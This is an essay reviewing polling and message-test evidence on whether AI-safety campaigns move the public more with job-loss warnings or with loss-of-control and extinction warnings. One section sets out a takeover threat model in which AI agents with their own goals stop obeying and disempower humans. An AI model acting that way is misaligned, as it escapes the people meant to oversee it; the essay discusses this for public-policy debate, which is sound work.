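# Whether job loss moves the public more than AI safety warnings

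## What polls show about fear of job loss and fear of losing control of AI

Groups that campaign for limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have to choose which of the public's many worries about it to talk about. Some believe AI could one day kill or permanently disempower humanity, and much of their public communication has described that danger directly. Others think the public cares far more about work, and that warnings about unemployment would win more support.

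Loss of control is the risk that advanced AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The two overlap, but an AI system could escape its operators' control and do only limited damage, and people could cause a catastrophe with AI that obeys them. A safety message is a public message about either risk, and a jobs message is one about AI causing unemployment, lower pay or less secure work.

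Whether campaigners emphasise job loss or loss of control matters because they depend on public pressure. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions largely decide issues that the public ranks low, and that in the United States this currently favours the technology lobby. Trippenbach and Scala have a stake in the answer because they work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, and recommend messages about everyday harms.

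### What "moving the public" can mean

"Moving the public" can mean four things. The level of concern is the share of people who say they are worried when a pollster asks about a risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think most important. Persuasion is a change in opinion that a message causes, measured against people who did not see it. Mobilisation is getting people to act, for example by voting on an issue, signing a petition or contacting a representative.

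People can worry about an issue without letting it affect their vote. Suppose 80% of a town's residents tell a pollster that plastic in the sea worries them, but all of them vote based on rents. A leaflet about plastic would also persuade few people there, since most already agree with it. Ordinary opinion polls measure the level of concern and sometimes salience. They can't measure persuasion, which requires a comparison group, and they provide only weak evidence of mobilisation, because they rely on people's guesses about what they would do.

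### The country's jobs and one's own

American pollsters have asked rather different questions about AI and the future of work but got similar answers. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. In that survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which draws on a survey with Bentley University, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The 2025 figure was down from 75% in the previous reading.

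Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the steepest rise. In its telephone poll of 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March 2026, 70% thought advances in AI were likely to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. The question did not specify a time period.

Expectations of job losses rose most among young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s expecting fewer jobs went from 61% to 73% in Pew's data, and Gallup recorded a rise from 62% to 75% in a single year. But McClain and Park found that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026, so the shift seems specific to work.

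However, all three job questions measure what people expect, rather than how much they worry. Someone who expects fewer jobs in 20 years may dread it, or may be unconcerned because they are about to retire.

The numbers fall sharply when pollsters ask people about their own jobs. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 18% of the 23,717 employees Gallup surveyed from 4 to 19 February 2026 thought it very or somewhat likely that their job would be eliminated within five years because of AI or automation. Fortune (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 15% and gives the survey's fuller wording, "new technology, automation, robots or AI". In Gallup's 2025 workforce survey, half of employees said losing their job to such technology was "not at all likely" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

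Part of this gap comes from the questions' different time frames, since a person can consistently expect fewer jobs by 2046 and expect their own to be safe until 2031. But the time frames can't explain all of it, because Quinnipiac University found a similar gap when neither of its questions gave a date. More than 70% of both white-collar and blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities for people in general, while 30% of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete (up from 21% a year earlier). Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

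Workers who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but expect to keep their own may be realistic. If AI removed one job in five, everyone who had predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the workers who had expected to keep theirs. The pattern also extends beyond the United States. *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of polling by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a worried minority across countries.

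Contact with AI seems to make people more afraid of losing their own jobs. Kemp reports that 23% of employees whose organisations have adopted AI expect to lose their job. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, finds that people who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely to have this fear as people who use it a few times a month or year. If that relationship holds, the share of people who fear for their own jobs could rise further as adoption spreads.

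Asking the question differently can also produce a much higher figure for personal job loss. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a firm that tests political videos for their effect on support for Democrats, includes a March 2026 survey in which 56% were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job to AI within a year. That question covered the whole family and asked about concern, whereas Gallup had asked about likelihood. Mentioning AI also apparently adds some worry. Only 52% in the same survey were concerned about someone in the family losing a job within a year for any reason, which should worry at least as many people because it includes losing a job to AI.

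### Fear of losing control

Many people worry about AI's effect on jobs, but the same respondents worry at least as much about some other AI risks, which weakens the case for talking about jobs. For Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), pollsters surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60% were concerned about loss of control, 57% about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The same paper cites a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 77% worried about its use to stir up political chaos.

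The percentages match, but the share of Americans who expect job losses has been rising, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60% across various polls. They also note that most people think AI catastrophes are unlikely. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that a danger concerns them and still think it probably won't happen.

Travis M.'s *Study Report*, written for the website Clearer Thinking, describes a smaller American study in which 403 people rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. They used a five-point scale from "not at all concerned" to "extremely concerned". Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control. The elimination of jobs was fourth. Concentration of power and autonomous weapons came next, and ceding increasing control to AI systems was seventh. Ideological bias, plagiarism,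 discrimination, inequality and secret use of AI ranked eighth to twelfth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, was thirteenth. Only low-quality AI content, relationships with AIs and the possible suffering of AI systems worried people less.

Job loss ranked above loss of control in that list, but the ranking is weak evidence that people fear it more. With 403 respondents, many neighbouring items have overlapping margins of error, and every concern except AI suffering averaged above "somewhat concerned". The two items closest to loss of control also don't quite match it. One describes people gradually handing over decisions, and the other covers superintelligence in general, including the possibility that a single person controls it.

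The item on relationships tied for the top of the three Seismic figures but came fifteenth out of 16 here, probably in large part because Seismic's figure was about AI disrupting relationships, while Travis M. asked about bonds with AI companions. The three-place gap between jobs and ceding control looks small by comparison.

Two other results from this study are more reliable. First, people who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. This fits a broadly anxious public better than one split between people worried about jobs and people worried about control. Second, 55% reported high concern about AI's effect on society and 35% about its effect on their own lives, so the gap between worry for the country and worry for oneself extends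 well beyond employment.

The comparison is harder to make for 2026 because the Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac reports give no figure for loss of control from a question worded like their job questions. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a multi-country poll in June in which job displacement, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors were all among the most common fears, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Early in the year, Blue Rose Research asked Americans whether AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful, and 69% said harmful. That is about as high as Pew's figure for jobs, but the two figures aren't equivalent, because Blue Rose asked about a hypothetical.

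### How high AI ranks

Many people are concerned about AI, but it has so far been a low priority for the public. In Seismic's 2025 survey, more than half the respondents had some fear about AI, yet they ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

The most demanding measure is an open question that Gallup asks Americans each month, without offering a list of answers: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tables for March to September 2026, the category for advancing computers and technology never rose above 1%. Unemployment, which might include some fear of AI, ranged only from 1% to 3%, while government and poor leadership drew between 25% and 30%. The samples are small (the July round, in Gallup (2026), had 1,200 adults and a margin of error of four points), so changes of a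 point or two mean nothing. Still, hardly any Americans name technology or jobs as the country's main problem, let alone jobs lost to AI.

Very few people name AI in response to Gallup's open question, but many more call it important when a poll prompts them. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted from 8 to 12 October 2026, which let people count many issues as among the most important to their vote. In that poll, 35% included AI, while 85% included the economy, 84% the cost of living and 69% health care.

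AI also appears to be becoming more important to the public. Blue Rose Research ranked it 29th of 39 issues in early 2026, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Neither finding separates the different concerns about AI, so the rise could come from jobs, data centres, children's use of chatbots or fear of losing control.

Despite the issue's low salience, most respondents support AI safety rules when pollsters ask about them. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which focuses on American technological competitiveness. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among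 both Republicans and independents. EconoTimes reports a similar result from a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, in which 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

It isn't clear which fear explains these majorities. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, so a person who cared only about leaked medical records would count as a supporter. Gallup also did not ask which rules people had in mind. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, a goal that could conflict with strict limits. Still, support for rules is so high that campaigners would probably gain more by getting existing supporters to care enough to act than by persuading more people to support regulation in general.

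### From a worry to a message

Pew found that 71% of respondents expected fewer jobs, and about half of the rest were unsure. That is not enough to conclude that campaigners should lead with jobs. Because the belief is already common, a message that only repeats the forecast has a limited number of people to convince, and a less familiar danger may leave more room for persuasion. On the other hand, a familiar worry may be easier to build on, because campaigners can skip the explanation and go straight to what should be done.

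Extra information may not shift people's concern much. In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. gave half the participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and the other half a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because this is an average across all 16 concerns, it doesn't show whether the effect differed between job loss and loss of control. The texts were also not campaign messages.

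When Blue Rose Research asked how the government should protect Americans from AI job losses, 54% chose creating good jobs, 17% direct income support and 15% no intervention. The options didn't include limits on AI itself, so the survey can't show how many people would have chosen them. It does show that people can worry about losing work to AI and favor a remedy that doesn't restrict the most advanced systems.

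Seismic's later message test, which made people choose between competing messages, addresses the question more directly than any of these polls. Its focus groups are also a reason to be cautious about the job figures. Trippenbach and colleagues write that participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

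## Four views on what safety groups should say first

Campaigners can agree on all of these figures and still disagree about what to say. Some would start with jobs and other harms that people already feel, while others would start with extinction. Some doubt that safety groups should seek mass public support, especially through the politics of work. Others see no need to choose between jobs and extinction, because they think mass unemployment and loss of control are parts of one process.

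### Start with harms people already feel

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail for psychological reasons. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they tend to push the subject away. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario where AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Most adults know someone who has lost a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people engage poorly with information that has no connection to their own lives.

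Trippenbach and colleagues cite Google searches as part of their evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through several years of prominent warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This fits their theory, but a simpler explanation could also be that news of a death attracts more searches than a forecast does. They concede that search data are a limited proxy and that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms operate when people think about AI.

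For Trippenbach and colleagues, felt harms are only the starting point. If parents demanded action over chatbots and suicide, the resulting laws could make companies test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for damage. A regulator could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. This would be spillover, where action on one concern produces laws or institutions that also address another. The researchers compare it to environmental politics, where air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one durable agenda. They admit that spillover might not happen, because public pressure could stall at shallow fixes, such as age restrictions on chatbots, or provoke the industry into organising against regulation.

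Their worked example is about children, but it looks harder to lead people from concern about job loss to support for safety measures. Safety tests are an obvious answer to a chatbot that encourages suicide, because the chatbot has gone wrong. But an AI system that replaces a bookkeeper is doing what its buyer paid for, so no audit would stop it.

Campaigners on the left get around this by making the companies' power the issue. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, calls worries about jobs, surveillance and data centres "symptoms" of an unaccountable set of billionaires concentrating enormous power. He thinks people worried about extinction are fighting the same thing. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but told Transformer that "we have to take side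 roads to get to the destination". In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (2026), themayadecline, who ran New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign, argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk would also cut AI companies' profits, so safety groups face the kind of fight that organised labour has always had.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) go further in *Automation and its Discontents*, concluding that a lasting ban on research into advanced AI may have to come through workers' movements. They think it is unreliable to wait for an AI accident to shock the public, because companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch and a large one may come too late. Mass layoffs are harder to explain away, and unions may be better than small safety organisations at coordinating across borders. But workers' movements can only win a ban this way if job losses arrive quickly.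 In a slow transition, governments can manage discontent with small concessions, and workers may blame redundancy on their own failure to retrain, as many people in Seismic's focus groups already did.

Sterri and Skjelbred's argument implies that safety advocates might do better to oppose labour protections or a universal basic income, at least for a while. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They grant that this is ethically dubious, and that high unemployment could feed authoritarian politics and make an international ban less likely. The plan also requires some advocates to speed up automation while others organise the people it hurts. It would undermine itself if the public found out, and it has been published in a journal.

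AI could also become dangerous before firms have used it to replace many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors want profits along the way, so companies have to sell each generation of models to pay for the next. They may be right about the funding, but a company can sell one model while running a much more capable one internally.

### Say extinction plainly

Gabriel Alfour, who advises the campaign group ControlAI, thinks safety groups have spent a decade finding respectable reasons to avoid talking about extinction risk. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Alfour (2026) describes political work as four steps: get people's attention, inform them, persuade them to care, and give them something to do. Experts had warned ControlAI that extinction lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. ControlAI raised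 it anyway, briefing over 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year. Of these, 112 backed its campaign, which names extinction risk and calls for binding regulation. Alfour also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Most of the lawmakers had never heard of the problem, and Alfour says that persuading them once they had was "literally the easiest step".

Alfour also makes a moral argument, which no message test could settle. He thinks that if someone works on AI policy because they believe AI might kill everyone, it is dishonest not to make that clear.

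It's hard to judge how impressive the 112 supporters are. If all of them came from among the lawmakers ControlAI briefed, up to three in four said yes, which is a high rate even though people who accept a briefing are probably more open to it. But a commenter on Alfour's post counted only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among them. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up five of the MPs and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. For comparison, 33 MPs had recently signed a motion about the harms of chatbots. Signing commits a lawmaker to little, and another commenter doubted that lawmakers who endorse a statement would also pass a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Alfour says he wants a series of increasingly difficult public commitments, which seems the right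 test, and the campaign has so far shown only the early ones. *Best practices already exist* reports that one person at ControlAI has since got a cross-party group of Canadian MPs on record.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, accepts that ControlAI's message works on parliamentarians but calls extinction the wrong way to get voters to protest, sign petitions or write letters. Both claims could easily be true, because a lawmaker considers unlikely disasters as part of the job and gets a private briefing from someone who can answer questions, while a voter gets a poster or a short video.

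PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, has tried recruiting the public through issues other than extinction risk. One former organiser had expected people who joined for any reason to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser gave up on this after about a year. The administrators of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material but got no response, and media campaigns about copyright got little attention. The organiser now thinks that everything PauseAI does should lead with extinction, including protests about narrower issues such as Google DeepMind breaking its safety commitments.

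This is one person's account of a few attempts, which were about art and copyright rather than employment in general. Joining a group that worries about extinction is also a demanding test, since an artist could ignore PauseAI and still vote for strict AI laws. Still, Sherman's approach depends on other concerns leading people to AI safety, and that didn't begin to happen with these artists.

### Be wary of job politics and mass movements

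Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects job loss from AI to become a political issue whether or not safety groups raise it, and to draw attention and political support away from their concerns. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics* (2025), he gives three reasons why labour issues tend to dominate the debates they enter. People notice job losses because they know someone affected and because the news constantly reports unemployment figures. Job security also strongly influences how they vote. And protecting jobs is one of the oldest promises in politics, so parties already have policies they can apply to AI, from job guarantees to bans on automating certain tasks.

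Good policies are scarcer. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht reviews the main proposals and finds that each fails technically or politically. A universal basic income, for example, would give people money without restoring the leverage they had as workers, and most Americans opposed it in 2020. If specialists have nothing better to offer, Leicht expects party operatives to propose their own policies and stop consulting the specialists.

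Leicht sees three options for safety advocates. One is to ally with the workers and industries that AI threatens, as supporters of California's AI safety bill SB 1047 did when they sought the backing of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Safety proposals might then benefit from a backlash against AI, but pro-technology officials would find them easier to dismiss. Another is to ally with people who want AI to transform the economy and argue only about how to do it safely. That might win over the current US government, but advocates would risk being on the wrong side when voters turn against AI.

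Safety groups could also stay out of partisan politics and pitch technical ideas to everyone. This avoids both kinds of backlash, but slowing AI development or building large international bodies is politically difficult, and neither party would have much reason to attempt it. If even a few organisations took sides, the whole field would look partisan.

Leicht left the choice open at first, but by September 2025 firmly opposed building a popular movement. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that movements need stable demands, while useful safety policies keep changing with the technology. A movement organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but no such count shows whether extinction has become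 less likely. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, to take over the movement.

He also fears that an organised movement would discredit the support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety funders had paid to organise it, politicians could have dismissed it. Activists' mistakes would also hurt experts' credibility, and Sherman is an example. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him calling burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down.

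This still leaves room for campaigns about work. Leicht favours narrow groups that can credibly speak for one constituency, such as labour. That would include a union campaigning on AI and jobs, but not a safety group campaigning on jobs as a way to bring up extinction.

In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht extends the worry to public attention itself. He argues that once an AI issue is prominent, policy on it follows the general political mood, and that voters will blame AI for unemployment whatever the cause. He accepts that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution, can't pass without public pressure. But a slightly wrong safety law can do harm, so he would rather settle safety laws quietly before the issue becomes prominent. He treats Senator Bernie Sanders' turn to AI safety as a case where the issue gained attention but lost precision. He admits that his approach delays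 the public's say, but argues that elected representatives deserve a chance to produce something voters can then judge.

McCoy replies in Transformer that this is "anti-politics", arguing that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Leicht that a movement narrowly about AI safety is a bad bet, but they don't believe politicians will take on the industry without public pressure. Leicht partly concedes this, calling it rational to raise the salience of AI when companies refuse to compromise. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* proposes a division of labour in which the public makes the issue impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. That would help with drafting the rules, but it wouldn't help if the movement demanded the wrong thing.

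Safety groups have already entered electoral politics. Less than three weeks before the midterm elections, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that campaign funds backing AI safety had become a major force. They also reported that Leading the Future, a fund set up to oppose AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. The field as a whole can no longer stay out of party politics, though individual organisations still can.

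### Treat the two risks as one

Some people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously reject the choice between warning about job loss and warning about extinction. They assume that companies will build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. People would then be competing with more capable agents that have different goals, and less and less of what humans want would happen.

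An AI that deliberately killed everyone would be an extreme example of humans losing power. People normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and AI agents could outcompete them at each of these without violence. If humans lost only their wages, the upheaval would be terrible, but they would probably survive it. However, it's hard to see how people could be useless as workers and still compete as investors or political strategists. Mass unemployment would therefore be the most visible part of a general loss of power, after which people would have only as much influence as AI chose to give them. One proponent says that asking whether someone worries more about losing work or losing power is like asking whether they wear a seat belt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

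The argument allows for exceptions. AI that cared about people could leave them unemployed but living well, and a sufficiently capable system might kill everyone before many people lost their jobs.

Critics reply that even total unemployment need not kill anyone. If one person controlled every AI system, and those systems did all the work and obeyed, that person and their family would still have food, so humanity would survive, however badly everyone else fared. Humanity would go extinct only if the systems also stopped obeying, and then the cause would be loss of control rather than unemployment. Defenders answer that they expect the systems to stop obeying, because nobody knows how to build an AI that cares even slightly about what any human wants.

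I think the critics win this exchange on logic.

The argument that AI could cause extinction depends mainly on the assumption that AI will have the wrong goals. Capable, obedient AI agents would be enough to cause mass unemployment, but extinction by this route requires agents that pursue goals of their own. A voter who doubts that AI will have such goals can accept the whole jobs forecast and still see no reason to fear extinction.

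Job loss and AI safety risks may need different remedies, even if they share a cause. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht says that 10% unemployment would lead to a pause on deploying AI, but not necessarily on developing it. People who fear for their jobs mostly object to AI systems being everywhere. A law against using AI agents at work could satisfy them while companies kept building stronger models for internal use, which is where Leicht thinks the most frightening loss-of-control scenarios begin. Sterri and Skjelbred have the same worry about a ban on deployment, and add that lifting it later would release much more capable systems all at once. Limits on building data centres might suit both people worried about jobs and people worried about safety. Leicht thinks such limits could attract a broad populist base, but doubts they would make AI much safer if development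 moved elsewhere.

### What the disagreement turns on

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how candid campaigners should be and how much say the public should have. Much of the rest depends on two factual questions.

One question is which message changes minds. Trippenbach and colleagues expect messages about jobs and children to persuade the public more than messages about extinction, and their own message test gives some support for this. Alfour expects people to care about extinction once someone tells them about it plainly. Experiments can test both predictions, provided they include a comparison group and measure what people do as well as what they say.

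The other is whether job politics will strengthen efforts to prevent loss of control of AI or displace them. McCoy, Sterri and Skjelbred expect an alliance with workers to strengthen the case for limits on dangerous AI, while Leicht expects the jobs agenda to take over. A survey experiment can't settle this, because the answer depends on what unions and politicians ask for once they have power. The early signs are mixed. Sanders spoke at a September 2026 conference hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, according to AFP's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026). That same month, however, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) described many on the left as dismissing such warnings as "criti-hype", an exaggeration of AI's power that benefits the technology companies.

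## What message tests and survey experiments found

The clearest way to compare jobs messages with safety messages would be to randomly assign people to read one about jobs, one about loss of control or extinction, or nothing, and then compare what the three groups believe and do. None of the studies below did exactly that. One asked people which messages they preferred, several compared a single kind of message with no message, and one used focus groups to see reactions to a script that combined jobs and safety messages.

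### Which message people pick

The message test that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on measures which messages people prefer. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make people most likely to act. They had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four random messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen.

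This technique, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly, as they tend to do when a survey asks about messages one at a time. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it appeared. If people pick a message as best 40 times and worst 15 times in 100 appearances, it scores (40 − 15) / 100 = +0.25. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best about as often as worst, so it would score about zero.

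Each screen produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. If readers put the 18 messages in the same order, the scores would be identical whether every message made every reader want to phone their representative or none had any effect on anyone. A high score therefore shows that a message did better than others on the list, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

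This is less of a problem when researchers want to know the ranking itself. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) uses the same technique to measure the salience of AI among national issues.

In the Seismic test, messages about jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The three messages about children scored the most consistently, so that theme depended least on wording. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme would have averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, a single message can change the average a lot. Still, each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample, so the broad order is unlikely to be due to chance.

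The paper's abstract ranks existential risk last in every demographic group, but in the results section it ranks last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, even though many of them must have retired.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, inequality or mental health. This doesn't fit well with the theory that reminders of death put people off, because a message about such weapons is surely a reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that tension between countries made the theme more effective. If so, people will respond to a message about mass death when they can picture how it might happen.

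Seismic has a stake in the result, and anyone who expects jobs messages to win may write better ones without meaning to. But the researchers say warnings of "mortal danger" first moved them to act, so they were not hostile to the losing theme.

The test also relied on people's guesses about what would make them act. Those guesses may be unreliable, because participants in Seismic's own focus groups seldom connected their fears about work with political action.

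### Whether a jobs message changes minds

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a persuasion experiment on 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI and robots to take over work in many occupations, including programming, teaching and nursing. Each group read a different arrival date for this AI (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported responses such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

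The texts had little effect. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about losing work than the control group, and support for the policies barely moved in any group. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found 2060, the most distant date, more believable than a claim that disruption was imminent.

The earliest of the three dates has now arrived, and a forecast that sounded far-fetched in early 2024 may sound less so today. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) found that 77% of registered voters were concerned about AI taking jobs, up nine points from June 2023. This rise doesn't contradict the experiment, because people can be unmoved by a paragraph about the future and still become worried later, when their employer starts using AI or a friend loses a job. But an experiment from March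 2024 can't show how today's more anxious public would respond to the same paragraph.

A larger experiment later that year found a clearer effect. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or no statement.

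Among people who read nothing, 64% thought politicians should intervene on AI and automation. The warning about jobs raised this by 6.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view by 12.1 points, mostly among people who were initially optimistic about the technology. This supports the suspicion that a jobs message has limited room to persuade, because pessimists already believe most of it.

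Battiston and colleagues may have found more movement than Menon and Zhang partly because their politician offered to do something, whereas Menon and Zhang's experts only made a forecast. The questions also differed. It is easy to agree that politicians should intervene, but on particular policies the warning's effects differed much less from those of the other statements. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Most of that increase seems to have come from simply bringing up the subject.

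The effect also didn't last. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to act. In the first survey, participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they gave it far more attention than a campaign video gets. But a real campaign can repeat its message for months, and a single reading is a poor guide to what that would do.

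Blue Rose Research has much more data on persuasion but measures a different outcome. The firm pooled survey experiments on over 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. In its example script, AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and big companies will keep the profits. The script then promises anyone who loses work to AI a new job, a protected income of up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, with corporations and billionaires paying.

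A viewer might like that video because of the health care. Support for Democrats is also a poor measure of support for limits on AI, particularly as the script doesn't propose any. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the 75% figure has no credible basis and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation". This doesn't undermine the measured effect on party support, since a false claim can still persuade people, but a campaign unwilling to use such a figure can't count on the same effect. Blue Rose's report also includes no comparison with videos about loss of control or extinction, which is the comparison safety groups would need.

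### Whether a safety message changes minds

The best evidence on extinction messages comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three persuasion experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Three groups each read five news headlines with opening paragraphs, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real stories in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and the third only about benefits. A control group read nothing.

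Headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly as if one reader in four had moved up a point. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted their results because with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Both increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment, but a rise of 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, also used in the third experiment, did not.

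Five short news items shifted what people believed, at least for the length of a survey. This counts against the suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. But the shift was small, and people can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting one or doing anything about it.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. If it did, people who read the extinction headlines should have become less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they instead rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms slightly higher, by 0.18 points out of 5. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 10-point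 scale, just short of significance after the adjustment. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, where the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. The scale may partly explain this, since a person who rates the impact of misinformation at 8 can rate extinction only two points higher.

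The more important question for campaigners who want to lead with jobs is whether a jobs message makes people more or less afraid of losing control of AI. The results for extinction headlines can't answer it, because the effect may not be the same in both directions. People who hear that AI could kill everyone have a reason to think it is powerful enough to take their job, but people who hear that it could take their job learn little about whether it will obey its makers. Hoes and Gilardi included a group that read about immediate harms, but those headlines covered present dangers in general, and their article focuses on the extinction headlines.

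The experiments also measure individual opinions. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that extinction warnings could draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms even if the public still cares about both.

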